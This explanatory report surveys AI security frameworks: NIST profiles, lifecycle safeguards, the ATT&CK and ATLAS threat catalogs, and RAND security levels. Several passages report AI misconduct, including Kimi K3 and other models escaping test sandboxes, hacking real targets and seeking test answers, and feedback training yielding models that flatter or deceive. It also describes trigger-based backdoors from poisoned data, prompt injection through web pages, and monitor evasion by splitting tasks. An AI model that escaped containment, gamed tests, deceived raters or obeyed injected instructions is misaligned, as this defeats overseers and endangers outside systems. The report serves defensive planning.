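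NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with a fuller public draft in 2026. It collected comments until January 30, held a workshop that month, and ran three online sessions in April and May. But in November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, report that participants discussed how to keep the profile stable over time and asked for guidance on specific risks and consistent terms for AI. The government changed the main term some months later.

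NIST has moved faster on incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the three agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents break out of their operators' limits during training or testing. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would address some of the harms that the overlays and the Cyber AI Profile leave out.

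The catalog that was missing in 2023 still does not exist. Developers can use SP 800-53, with some unfinished guidance on how to apply it, to secure AI systems. The guidance for preventing harm that a secure, correctly running model might do consists of general outcomes, suggested actions and the new practices for one type of incident.

### Unknown threats

The best argument for the functional approach is that some measures work against attacks that nobody has foreseen. An agent that cannot reach the payroll files cannot leak them, whether a hacker has tricked it, a bug has made it malfunction or it has developed an aim of its own. A list of known attacks might not have included what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but developers can block every route to the internet for agents under test without predicting why an agent might try to use one.

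Ee and colleagues support this argument with reasoning rather than data. General measures help only if they cover what the attacker targets, and a company may consider access to its files and networks but overlook the tool that lets an agent message customers. The outcomes in NIST's frameworks reflect the developer's perspective, and Ee and colleagues warn that they may not reveal how an attacker could get around a defense.

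### Choosing what comes first

Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the AI framework's generality makes it hard for companies to set priorities or spot gaps. The Cyber AI Profile has not solved this problem. Megas and colleagues call its rating of outcomes "a subjective exercise" that relies on experience and observation, and they expect organizations to change the ratings to suit their own circumstances.

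Some ratings are easy to dispute. NIST gives incident response plans a 3 for Secure, even though its advice includes cutting off a model's access to data and tools and restoring an earlier version. NIST still calls outcomes rated 3 "foundational" and wants organizations to consider them all, but a company short of money will probably do them last. After the incidents of 2026, a frontier developer would have good reason to give incident response plans a higher priority.

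The ratings also leave out cost, since Megas and colleagues say they do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule, a company should spend its next dollar where it reduces risk the most, which depends on the price of each option and on what the company already has. An outcome rated 2 that takes an afternoon may therefore be a better place to start than an outcome rated 1 that takes a year. The ratings are a reasonable first guess for a company that has not analyzed its own risks, but they are a poor substitute for that analysis.

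### Outcomes on paper

Ee and colleagues think that focusing on outcomes should keep companies from treating a framework as a checklist, provided they apply it well. For example, a company focused on outcomes would check whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring program, rather than only confirming that the program is installed.

However, the wording of many outcomes makes the easier course tempting. Under Map 1.1, the organization must "understand" and document how people will use a system. An auditor may not be able to tell whether a good document took months of work or was copied in an afternoon. AI makes the copying easier. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a draft guide that NIST released in August 2026 on using AI to compare an organization with the Cybersecurity Framework. In one example, an AI system reads a company's policies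 and marks them as aligned, partly aligned, misaligned or missing. This could save a security team weeks of reading, but a written policy can be aligned even if nobody follows it. NIST warns that the guide's examples are not assessment methods and that qualified people should review the results.

Legal incentives also give companies a reason to take these frameworks seriously. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the voluntary Cyber AI Profile as the standard of reasonable care. Colorado's original AI law, which the state replaced in 2026, recognized the AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for a legal defense. These incentives also reward the companies with the best records, whose safeguards may not be the best.

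*AAGATE* (2025) describes NIST's AI framework as essential for the "what" and "why" of governing AI but says that it leaves the technical details open. The paper proposes a platform that monitors agents continuously and can contain them when something goes wrong. The gap is real, although pointing it out also helps the paper promote its own platform. An agent can take hundreds of actions before a committee can meet to review the first, so software needs to enforce at least some of the framework's outcomes as the agent works.

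A company can avoid complying only on paper by attaching a test to each important outcome. For Manage 2.4, staff could try to shut down a running agent without warning and time how long it takes. For PR.AA-05, they could search for accounts that still work after their owners have left. These tests take more work than reading documents, which is another reason to choose a few outcomes and test them well.

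Testing each outcome separately would still not show whether the measures behind those outcomes are independent. Suppose a developer uses one logging system to detect intruders, to reconstruct what an agent did, and to decide which version of a model is safe to restore. It can report success under Detect, Respond and Recover, but an intruder who switches off the logs weakens all three at once. NIST's six functions are categories of work, so covering them all does not by itself create six layers of defense. To find out how many layers it has, the developer must also trace what each measure depends on.

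## How are safeguards assigned to the stages of a model's life?

The lifecycle approach gives every stage of a model's life, from the first plan to everyday use by customers, its own safety and security work. It is meant to keep developers from doing some of that work too late, which can happen even when they cover all of NIST's functions. For example, a company might first test its new model's knowledge of pathogens a week before launch. By then it has paid for the training, and its cheapest remaining options are to filter the model's answers or delay the launch. Ee and colleagues took the idea from two methods for building secure software.

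### Building security into software

Microsoft developed its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in the early 2000s as a set of mandatory practices for its own programmers. It has five main phases, in which developers set a program's requirements, design it, write it, verify it and release it. Security training comes before these phases and incident response after them. A 2010 version assigned 16 practices to particular phases. For instance, in the design phase, engineers consider how someone might attack the program.

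The SDL suits projects that go through each phase once, in order. Some aviation programmers still work this way, but most programmers now work in short cycles and release updates continually. DevSecOps, short for "development, security and operations", suits this pace. The people who write a program work closely with those who secure it and run it, and automated tests check each change. If the operators of a shopping site notice a strange pattern of logins on Monday, the programmers might release a fix on Tuesday. Practitioners often draw the process as an endless loop, but as of 2023 they had not agreed on exactly what it must include.

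Neither method fits AI exactly. Static analysis, a common security practice in which a tool searches code for errors without running it, can find bugs in the program that trains a model but not in the model itself. Quick fixes are also harder because training a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a developer that finds a problem in the training data can't quickly retrain the model.

Both methods encourage people to "shift left", or deal with problems earlier on a timeline that runs from left to right. A fault is usually cheaper to fix early, when less depends on the faulty part. Ee and colleagues compare late fixes to discovering after a skyscraper is finished that nobody tested the steel inside its concrete. Early work also makes later work possible. If programmers don't plan from the start to record security events, they may write code in which a break-in leaves no clear trace.

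In 2023, most AI safety proposals applied late in development, when developers would test a finished model and fix the problems they found. Ee and colleagues expected this to get harder as models became more powerful and complex, and wanted governments to fund research on safer designs and training methods. They cited the null pointer, a reference in a program that points to nothing. The computer scientist Tony Hoare invented it in the 1960s and later called it a "billion dollar mistake" because attackers had exploited it for decades.

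Shifting left works best for foreseeable problems. To filter training data, developers must decide in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and they can't always predict what a model will be able to do with the rest. So when risks are hard to assess, developers also need strong safeguards at the later stages.

### The six stages

Ee and colleagues propose six stages, adapted from a scheme that NIST and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) use for all kinds of AI systems.

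The first stage is planning and design. Before paying to train a model, developers can write down what it must and must not do, and later judge it by that standard. In the most safety-critical aviation software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfills it, and all code back to a requirement, so that the program has no unexplained functions. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. A developer can test whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but can't identify the part of the model that guarantees the refusal.

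While collecting data, developers can remove harmful material and check that nobody has tampered with the rest. But a small amount of planted text can corrupt a model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Finding 250 documents among the many millions in a training set is very difficult.

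During training and alignment, developers can use human feedback to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and give truthful answers. But the people who rate the answers make mistakes, and optimizing too hard for their approval can produce a model that flatters or deceives them.

The fourth stage is evaluation and mitigation. Red teams try to provoke dangerous behavior in a closed test environment, or sandbox, and developers try to fix what they find. The sandbox may fail. In August 2026, researchers revealed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped from one during tests in Britain. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that it reached the internet through a configuration flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was looking for the answers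 to the test. Such an escape can make the test score meaningless and put outsiders at risk. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reports that models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also escaped in the preceding weeks and hacked real targets.

In staged deployment, a company first gives the model to a small group of trusted users, and gives it to more people only if nothing goes wrong. But trusted users may never try what a criminal would. A model can also become more capable after its release. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation that further training or new ways of prompting could cause sudden jumps in ability, so an assessment that was accurate at launch can go out of date.

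The last stage is operation and monitoring. A company can respond to misuse by banning a user, limiting how often people use the model, removing a feature or shutting the model down, but it has to notice the misuse first. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe users who break a harmful task into smaller steps, each of which may look innocent to a monitor.

### Stages and layers

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update divides safeguards into four layers. The first consists of training methods that limit what a model learns or will do. The second is deployment safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers. The third is monitoring after release, which includes watermarks, hidden patterns that help people recognize AI-generated text, images or sound. The fourth is societal resilience, which the update mentions only for completeness.

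Similar words have different meanings in the two schemes. A filter that checks customers' requests is a deployment safeguard in the four-layer scheme, but running it each day falls under operation and monitoring in the six-stage scheme. A company that uses both schemes should therefore match their categories by the tasks they cover rather than by name.

Planning and evaluation are two of the six stages, but neither has a layer in the four-layer scheme. This makes sense because a test doesn't protect anyone unless someone acts on the result. Resilience is one of the four layers but not one of the six stages, because most of it, such as a hospital's backup records, is outside a developer's control.

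Watermarks offer weaker protection than the other layers. If a criminal sends a company's accounts department a fake video of the chief executive, a watermark helps only if someone checks for it in time. Bengio and colleagues also report that people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple edits. Watermarks may be mainly useful for investigating a fraud afterward.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can leave out the second layer. The first layer then matters much more, because every copy of the model comes with the effects of training.

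### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tested one such early safeguard on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by measuring the model's hacking ability with and without it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

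Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
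| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 percentage points over K3. The filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The share of tasks the model could not solve doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That might matter to an attacker who needs to break into one particular system, but it would matter much less to one who will take any victim, because about four out of five attacks still work.

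The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtering went some way towards that aim, because without it K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test. Leading closed models are better still. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that three of them scored between 83 and 100 on ExploitBench, a separate test of the same kind of skill, while K3.1 Pro scored 74.7. But the developer of a closed model can watch for hacking and ban the user, so a criminal may prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody is watching.

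The effect was probably small because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can trace a crash to a memory error already has much of the skill it needs to exploit the error, and a developer that removed this skill would have a worse product. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Hacking is complex too, so the Kimi result suggests that overlap with useful skills also matters. Filtering out detailed work on pathogens might make little difference to most customers, but coding is one of the main things they pay for.

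Moonshot also filtered fairly late. Its announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering K3's original training data would have been a fuller shift left, but Moonshot would have had to foresee the problem at least one model earlier.

Filtering seems to last longer than other safeguards for open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping British and American government testers develop attacks. Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which researchers reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Restoring what filtering left out should take more work, because someone has to supply the missing knowledge.

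The license for K3.1 Pro lets people modify and retrain the model, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, which is far too much for a home computer but manageable for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

### What the 2023 commitments left out

A company can also use the stages to look for missing safeguards. Ee and colleagues did this with the commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the White House in July 2023. They left out an eighth commitment, to use AI on society's greatest challenges, because it did not clearly address risks from AI. The table shows where they placed the other seven commitments.

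| Commitment | Functions in NIST's AI framework | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test security inside and outside the company | Govern, Map, Measure | Evaluation and mitigation |
| Share information about safety and attempts to get around safeguards | Govern | Several |
| Protect model weights from hackers and insiders | None (the Cybersecurity Framework fits better) | Several |
| Let outsiders find and report weaknesses | Measure | Operation and monitoring |
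| Mark AI-generated content | Govern, Measure, Manage | Evaluation and mitigation |
| Publish a model's abilities and limits | Govern, Map | Staged deployment |
| Research risks to society | Govern, Map | Planning and design |

The commitments covered testing and information sharing well, but the companies did not promise any specific response if a test went badly. They also did not commit to monitoring their models after release or to having a plan for incidents. The commitments did not give staff the authority to manage risks or make leaders accountable for them. No commitment applied specifically to data collection or training, the two stages at which developers do the most to determine what a model can do.

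Ee and colleagues checked only whether each subject appeared in the commitments, not whether several independent safeguards backed it. They acknowledge that the companies never meant the list to be complete.

Companies have since closed much of the first gap in their written policies. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced frameworks that link test results to action. Under its framework, for example, Meta does not release a model that it rates as high risk. Companies added safeguards to several models in 2025, which shows that test results can affect a release. However, Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk and that no standard outside audits existed. The *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also notes that outsiders struggle to verify whether companies follow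 their frameworks.

The gap in monitoring is partly closed. Some developers now watch for misuse in real time, and European and Californian rules cover incident reporting. But studies cited in the 2025 update found that even leading companies often had no system for linking incidents to their safety documents. For instance, if an agent escapes from a sandbox, the company may not update the document that describes the sandbox as secure.

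There is less evidence of progress on internal governance. The OECD studied 20 organizations that had reported on their risk management and found that few systematically checked whether their written controls worked in practice. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks name nobody who can cut back a deployment, which also suggests that this gap is still open. At the early stages, at least one developer, Moonshot, now does some of the missing work through its filtering.

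Even well-chosen commitments may not be kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

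Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public by the end of 2024. A company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop models, so the 17 percent probably makes security look worse than it was. But the White House had set up no way to check, so outsiders might not be able to tell a company that protected its weights well from one that did nothing.

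### Work that belongs to no single stage

Protecting weights also shows what the lifecycle approach can miss. The weights exist from training onward. The training team may guard its own machines while testers copy the model to theirs, and operators later copy it to servers in several countries. If each team follows a checklist for its own stage, they may all protect the copies they are using without anyone being responsible for deleting the old ones. The functional approach can make protecting the weights a single job with one person in charge.

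The approach was also less ready to use than NIST's frameworks because in 2023 the field had no agreed list of activities for each stage. A company had to write its own list and could easily miss something. Ee and colleagues wanted the Frontier Model Forum to develop a shared list.

A developer's list of stages also covers only what the developer does. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, outside programmers began using it to build agents that could act by themselves. The programmers themselves decided what these agents could access and who supervised them. Ee and colleagues advise developers to plan for such uses, especially in the later stages.

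Planning is harder when other people can change the model. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro and retrains it starts a new lifecycle at Moonshot's last stage, with different data and perhaps no testing. People have already done this with image generators. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified versions of open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

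## How have catalogs of attacker behavior been extended to AI?

The functional and lifecycle approaches start from the developer's own work, so they can leave openings that only an attacker would look for. In the threat-based approach, defenders start with the methods that attackers have used or that research suggests are possible, and check whether their safeguards would stop, or at least reveal, each one. Ee and colleagues think this approach matters most against governments, criminal groups and other persistent opponents, who deliberately search for gaps. The approach does little about harms that involve no attacker.

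### From the kill chain to ATT&CK

The arms maker Lockheed Martin describes a cyberattack as a "kill chain" of seven steps, which the attacker must complete in order. For a gang that wants to steal a model's weights, the steps might look like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the gang finds out which engineers can reach the weights.
2. Weaponization: it prepares a malicious file.
3. Delivery: it emails the file to an engineer.
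4. Exploitation: the file takes advantage of a flaw in the engineer's software.
5. Installation: a hidden program gives the gang a way back in.
6. Command and control: the gang sends that program instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the gang copies the weights.

A defender who blocks any one step stops the whole attack. If a company has an independent 30 percent chance of blocking each step, the gang completes all seven 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent, of the time.

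Real attackers do not always follow the steps, however. If the gang buys an engineer's password, it can skip steps 2 to 5, and its chance of success rises to 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The steps are also too broad for a defender to act on. "Exploitation" covers thousands of flaws, and no single product deals with them all.

The second problem was one reason MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, created the ATT&CK catalog. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is an intermediate goal of the attacker, such as stealing passwords or staying hidden, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The tactics have no fixed order, so the catalog can describe an attacker who skips some and returns to others. Its entries are specific enough to match with particular defenses but general enough to apply to many systems.

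According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on organizations' networks. The version as a whole covers 182 groups of attackers. A government agency worried about APT29, a group linked to Russia, can look up that group's usual methods and rehearse against them. MITRE originally built ATT&CK for such exercises, in which one team imitates a known attacker and the defenders see how much they can detect.

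Defenders who organize their work around a catalog have to keep up with its changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the large defense evasion tactic into stealth and defense impairment. The security company SCYTHE considers the distinction real, because hiding from an alarm is different from breaking it, but notes that every detection rule and report that used the old name now needs correcting.

### Matching attacks with defenses

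By 2020 ATT&CK was widely used, but many users had trouble applying it. Ee and colleagues cite a survey by Basra and Kaushik of security professionals at 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in Britain, the United States and Australia. Eighty-one percent of the enterprises used ATT&CK, but only 57 percent of respondents found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools.

Other answers suggest why. Some 45 percent complained that ATT&CK did not work smoothly with their security products, and 43 percent had trouble matching recorded events with its tactics and techniques. For example, a product might report that an unknown program read a certain file. To use the catalog, an analyst has to work out which technique that event belongs to, and then which of the company's products would detect the same technique if the attacker used a different program.

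A list of attacks therefore needs a map to defenses. MITRE and its partners have linked ATT&CK's techniques to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53, and a separate MITRE project, D3FEND, links them to another set of security measures. Version 18 of ATT&CK, released in October 2025, added more of this material to the catalog itself. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) describes two additions: detection strategies, which outline how to detect a technique, and analytics, which give detailed logic for a particular platform. The October 2026 version has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for organizations' networks but only 44 mitigations, so it gives far more detail on detecting attacks than on preventing them.

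With such a map, a company can count its safeguards against each technique. Having none is a gap in breadth, and having only one means there is no depth. The count does not show whether the safeguards are independent or work as advertised, so a staged attack provides better evidence of protection.

The map also doesn't show which gap to close first. MITRE deliberately does not rank the techniques by importance, because a bank and a power company face different attackers. Basra and Kaushik found that the lack of ranking discouraged many organizations from using ATT&CK at all. Ee and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI, and think a long list of techniques is of little use to senior managers until someone has prioritized it.

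### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's counterpart for AI systems is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 version at about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, under 16 tactics. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, also counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The number of techniques and sub-techniques therefore grew by about half in eight months. That growth may partly reflect MITRE's increased work on the catalog, which it had begun to update monthly, rather than more inventive attackers.

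Two of the tactics have no equivalent in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the level of access an attacker has to the model. Someone who holds the weights can try many attacks that an ordinary customer cannot. AI Attack Staging covers preparations specific to attacking AI, such as training a stand-in model on one's own computers and testing attacks on it.

Most of the recent additions to MITRE ATLAS concern language models and agents. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes two of the entries on agents, one on theft of the credentials that an agent uses to reach other tools and one on web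 pages and documents that manipulate an agent's decisions.

The same project produced a faster way to study new incidents. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) examined attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. The researchers matched the attacks with ATLAS and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on. A company with little money may do best to put its first safeguard at a chokepoint.

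ATLAS now also rates the maturity of each technique based on the evidence for it, and users can filter the catalog by rating to help set priorities. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have shown a technique to work in an academic setting. A small company might reasonably put off defending against such techniques, but a frontier developer that is likely to face government hackers should not.

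OWASP, a community of software security specialists, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, followed by leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than it needs. OWASP has linked the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK.

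In 2023 Ee and colleagues doubted that tactics borrowed from ATT&CK suited AI. A spy in a computer network may spend months gaining access and hiding, whereas many attacks on a language model take one well-worded message from an ordinary customer. They suggested tactics more natural to AI developers, such as "compromise training pipeline" and "bypass guardrails", though they noted that attacks on AI might become more complex. MITRE has largely kept the structure borrowed from ATT&CK. That looks more sensible now than it did in 2023, because an attacker who takes over an AI agent may well steal credentials and move to other systems, as a human intruder would.

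### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

MITRE builds its catalogs mainly from particular incidents and demonstrations, while NIST sorts attacks by their properties. NIST's latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18.

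For example, a person who plants false documents on websites, hoping that a developer will collect them as training data, attacks at the training stage. This attacker must be able to change some of the data but may know nothing about the model. A person who questions a finished model to recover private records from its training data attacks later, has a different goal, and needs only a customer's account. These differences matter when choosing safeguards, because a filter on customers' questions might catch the second attacker but could not stop the first.

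The previous edition, from March 2025, treated predictive AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, separately from generative AI. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, it had a broad "misuse" class for attempts to get around a model's restrictions and a new section on agents. Agents share many of the weaknesses of language models but can do more damage because they have more capabilities. That edition also warned that no reliable benchmarks existed for judging how well the proposed countermeasures work, which limits what a developer can learn from any list of them.

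The new draft covers agents much more extensively. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and how to counter them. The draft indexes these attacks separately so that other documents can refer to each one precisely. If MITRE, OWASP and AI companies adopt the same terms, it will be easier to tell whether two reports describe the same attack.

### Attacks on models and attacks with models

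ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy deal mostly with attacks on AI systems, such as planting false training data. Ee and colleagues call this "effect on model" and contrast it with "effect on world", in which someone uses an AI system to harm other people or systems, for example by having it write thousands of fraudulent emails.

One crime can involve both an attack on a model and the use of that model to attack people. A swindler may get around a model's restrictions and then use its answers to defraud a bank's customers. But a swindler who downloads a model with weak safeguards can defraud them without attacking the model, so a catalog limited to attacks on models would not cover that crime.

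The distinction also affects who can respond, because the developer is in the best position to protect its own model, while banks, hospitals and email providers have to cope with what criminals do with it. When Ee and colleagues examined ATLAS in August 2023, they found a single, very general technique for harm to the outside world. They proposed a shared catalog of such harms, covering hacking, influence campaigns and dangerous scientific work. They thought it could support defense in depth for a whole society and help the US government judge which vital services AI puts at most risk.

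No single catalog of that breadth has followed, but companies' reports on misuse now partly catalog how attackers use AI for hacking. The most systematic is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK and found examples of all 14 tactics it then had.

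Most of these users wanted help with preparation. For instance, 69 percent used Anthropic's model Claude to develop attack tools, chiefly malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the few users who used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

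Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to calculate risk, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage, so someone who has built a working weapon but has no known victim can still get a high score. However, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

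The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score, at 0.27. One group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself. ATT&CK had an entry for each technique but none for an AI system that chooses and combines them, so a defender who relied on the catalog alone could have mistaken this group for an ordinary one.

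The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The data also include only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, and they exclude people who misuse downloaded models, who have no account to ban. The figures are therefore better evidence of what attackers try than of how common each method is.

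ATT&CK has started to include attacks that use AI, and Anthropic has been discussing changes to it with MITRE. An entry from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes the espionage campaign that targeted about 30 organizations, and another entry covers fake audio, images and video. The October 2026 version added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and more techniques that involve AI.

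AI companies also use these catalogs to plan ahead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies combine ATT&CK with the kill chain to find the steps of an attack where a model's help would matter most. If novices can already write a convincing email but cannot find a new software flaw, a developer should worry more about its model helping them find flaws. The kill chain is useful despite its simplicity, because the developer is looking for the step where most attackers get stuck. Neither the Forum's report nor Anthropic's study covers biological weapons or propaganda, so much of the catalog that Ee and colleagues wanted is still missing.

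### Should the catalogs be public?

A catalog that helps defenders prepare could also give attackers ideas. Ee and colleagues advise the catalog's owners to consider sharing it only with people who can fix the problems, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, or delaying publication until those people have fixed them. They worry that AI may give attackers the advantage, because a flaw in a model can be easy to exploit and hard to repair. A biological attack could likewise be easier to carry out than to counter.

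Software companies already delay publication in a similar way. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and the public once a patch is ready. This works less well for flaws that have no patch. If prompt injection can never be fully fixed, as David C suspects, waiting for a fix would mean never telling the companies that need to limit what their agents can do.

MITRE publishes its catalogs openly. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, used by everyone from small organizations to the largest corporations. Most small organizations would have no place in a closed forum. ATT&CK draws mainly on reports that are already public, so a skilled attacker learns little from an entry, while a hospital's only security specialist may learn a great deal. Openness also brings in contributions from outsiders. MITRE plans to go further with ATLAS by releasing code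 that imitates attacks on AI systems. This code would help a criminal more than a description would, but it would also let a company test its own chatbot without hiring experts.

Anthropic publishes anonymized patterns, and shares technical indicators and the results of its investigations with partners in government and industry. This division seems sensible for hacking, where thousands of organizations can act on a warning and most need only a general description. For example, a hospital can stop its email agent from sending out patient records without seeing the message that would trick the agent.

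The case for secrecy is much stronger for biological weapons. Few organizations could use a detailed list of ways a model might help make one, and a single reader with bad intentions could do enormous harm. Companies that screen DNA orders would need some of the details, but they could get them privately.

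## How are protections matched to how dangerous a model is?

With tiering, a developer sorts models by how dangerous they could be and applies stricter safeguards to the more dangerous ones. This avoids spending heavily to protect models that could do little harm. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That much monitoring would be wasteful for a model that only sorts customer emails, but well worth it for one that can break into well-defended networks.

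### Tiers in cybersecurity

The US government already sorts its contractors' data this way. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet a basic set of NIST requirements, SP 800-171. An agency can add the stricter requirements of SP 800-172 if the information belongs to a critical program, such as the design of a new fighter aircraft. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to protect against skilled, well-funded attackers, who often work for governments and may keep trying for years.

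SP 800-172 has three aims. A penetration-resistant architecture makes systems hard to break into, for example by requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation. Damage-limiting operations are planned on the assumption that some attackers will get in anyway, so staff watch the network around the clock and confine intruders quickly. Resilience and survivability keep essential work going during an attack, for instance by regularly rebuilding systems from a trusted copy. These aims closely resemble Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' prevention, response and resilience. NIST also asks for diverse components, so that malicious code written for one kind cannot spread to all of them.

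An agency can usually tell which tier a document belongs in because it knows what the document contains. Developers find it harder to tell which tier a model belongs in.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to model weights in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

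| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
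| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same hackers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A definition based on the attacker does not go out of date when new security technology appears. But it is harder to check than a list of controls, because a company that has never faced a thousand-person operation cannot be sure it would withstand one. RAND therefore also suggested security measures for each level.

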